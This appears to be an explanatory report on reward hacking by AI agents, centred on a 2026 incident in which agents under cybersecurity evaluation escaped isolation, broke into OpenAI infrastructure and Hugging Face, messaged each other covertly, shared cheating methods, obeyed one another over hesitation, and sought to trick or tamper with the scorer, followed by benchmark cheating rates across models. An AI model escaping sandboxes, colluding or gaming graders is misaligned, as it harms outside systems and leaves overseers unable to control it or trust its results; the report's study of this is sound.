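In July 2026, several models that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped from their isolated computers. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that OpenAI had not planned to release.

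In each task, an agent had to exploit a weakness in software to obtain a secret string called a flag. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have no solution. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for one another, which they were not supposed to be able to do, and began to share methods of cheating. Of the tasks they discussed, 93 per cent were among the 198 unsolved ones.

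Most of the agents soon worked out the correct flag without solving the task, but they kept going. Some had read in a paper about the evaluation that the grader also checked whether an agent had found the flag by exploiting the intended weakness. They reasoned that a flag obtained by cheating might not count, so many of them continued the attack on Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the grader did not make this check, so the extra effort could not improve their scores.

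This mistake is unusually good evidence of what the agents were pursuing. An agent trying to do the task would have kept working on the software or reported that it was stuck, and one trying only to produce the right flag would have stopped once it had one. These agents kept going because of a false belief about what the grader would accept. The models in Højmark's experiment similarly acted on false beliefs that the researchers had planted about the score.

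*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) supports this reading. It reports that the agents' most common stated reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. An agent that wanted to meet the scorer's requirements honestly would have looked for the intended weakness instead.

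A desire for the score explains how the incident began and why it lasted, but not everything the agents did as a group. Some ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer responded, which is strange behaviour for an agent that cares only about its own score. OpenAI describes agents that stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and information for the group. Others saw what was happening, called it unethical and refused to join. Agents also took on goals from one another. One hesitated over an unauthorised action, then went ahead when another agent told it to.

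OpenAI traces some of this to training. In a run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code and probed the limits of their tools. Training reinforced this behaviour. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that cheating in training is a plausible risk factor for such incidents, because Hacker-Opus behaved similarly but its earlier version did not.

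OpenAI later found that the setting also had a large effect on how often a model would compromise infrastructure during these tasks. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the software and instructions that ordinary ChatGPT users get. This fits the view that models behave differently in graded exercises. However, those instructions may also have told the model more about what not to do, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to grading.

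Anthropic's models have broken into outside systems during tests too. Anthropic could not find a single root cause, but it did find biased reasoning, which has become less common in its newer models. Its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added a test in which the model has to find a flag but has no permitted way to do so.

### How often current models cheat

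Rates of cheating vary widely between models and between tests. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a check, inferring the answer from nearby data or tampering with a function used in grading. The models took shortcuts in between 0 and 13.9 per cent of cases, and the rate depended on how developers had trained the model after pretraining. These rates are far below GPT-5's 76 per cent on impossible problems, probably in part because Thaman's tasks could be solved honestly.

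MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites Thaman's finding that when models cheated, they gave an explicit reason for the shortcut 72 per cent of the time, often presenting it as a legitimate way to solve the problem. So a model can say it is doing the task while it games the test, and its stated reasons are not enough to show which objective it has.

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat less. After the Hugging Face incident, the AI security company Gray Swan tested current models in 25 scenarios. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8 per cent, followed by three other OpenAI models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 came next, both at 4.1 per cent. Grok 4.7, Gemini 3.8 Flash and models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had rates of 10 per cent or more.

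Gray Swan says that developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. If each opportunity were independent, an agent that cheats 0.8 per cent of the time would have a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At 4.1 per cent, the chance would be over 98 per cent.

A low cheating rate also doesn't show why a model behaves well. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model that pursues its grader's approval may do very well on a test of honesty if it believes that the grader rewards honesty. Such a model could get the same result on a benchmark for cheating as one that aims to do the task itself.
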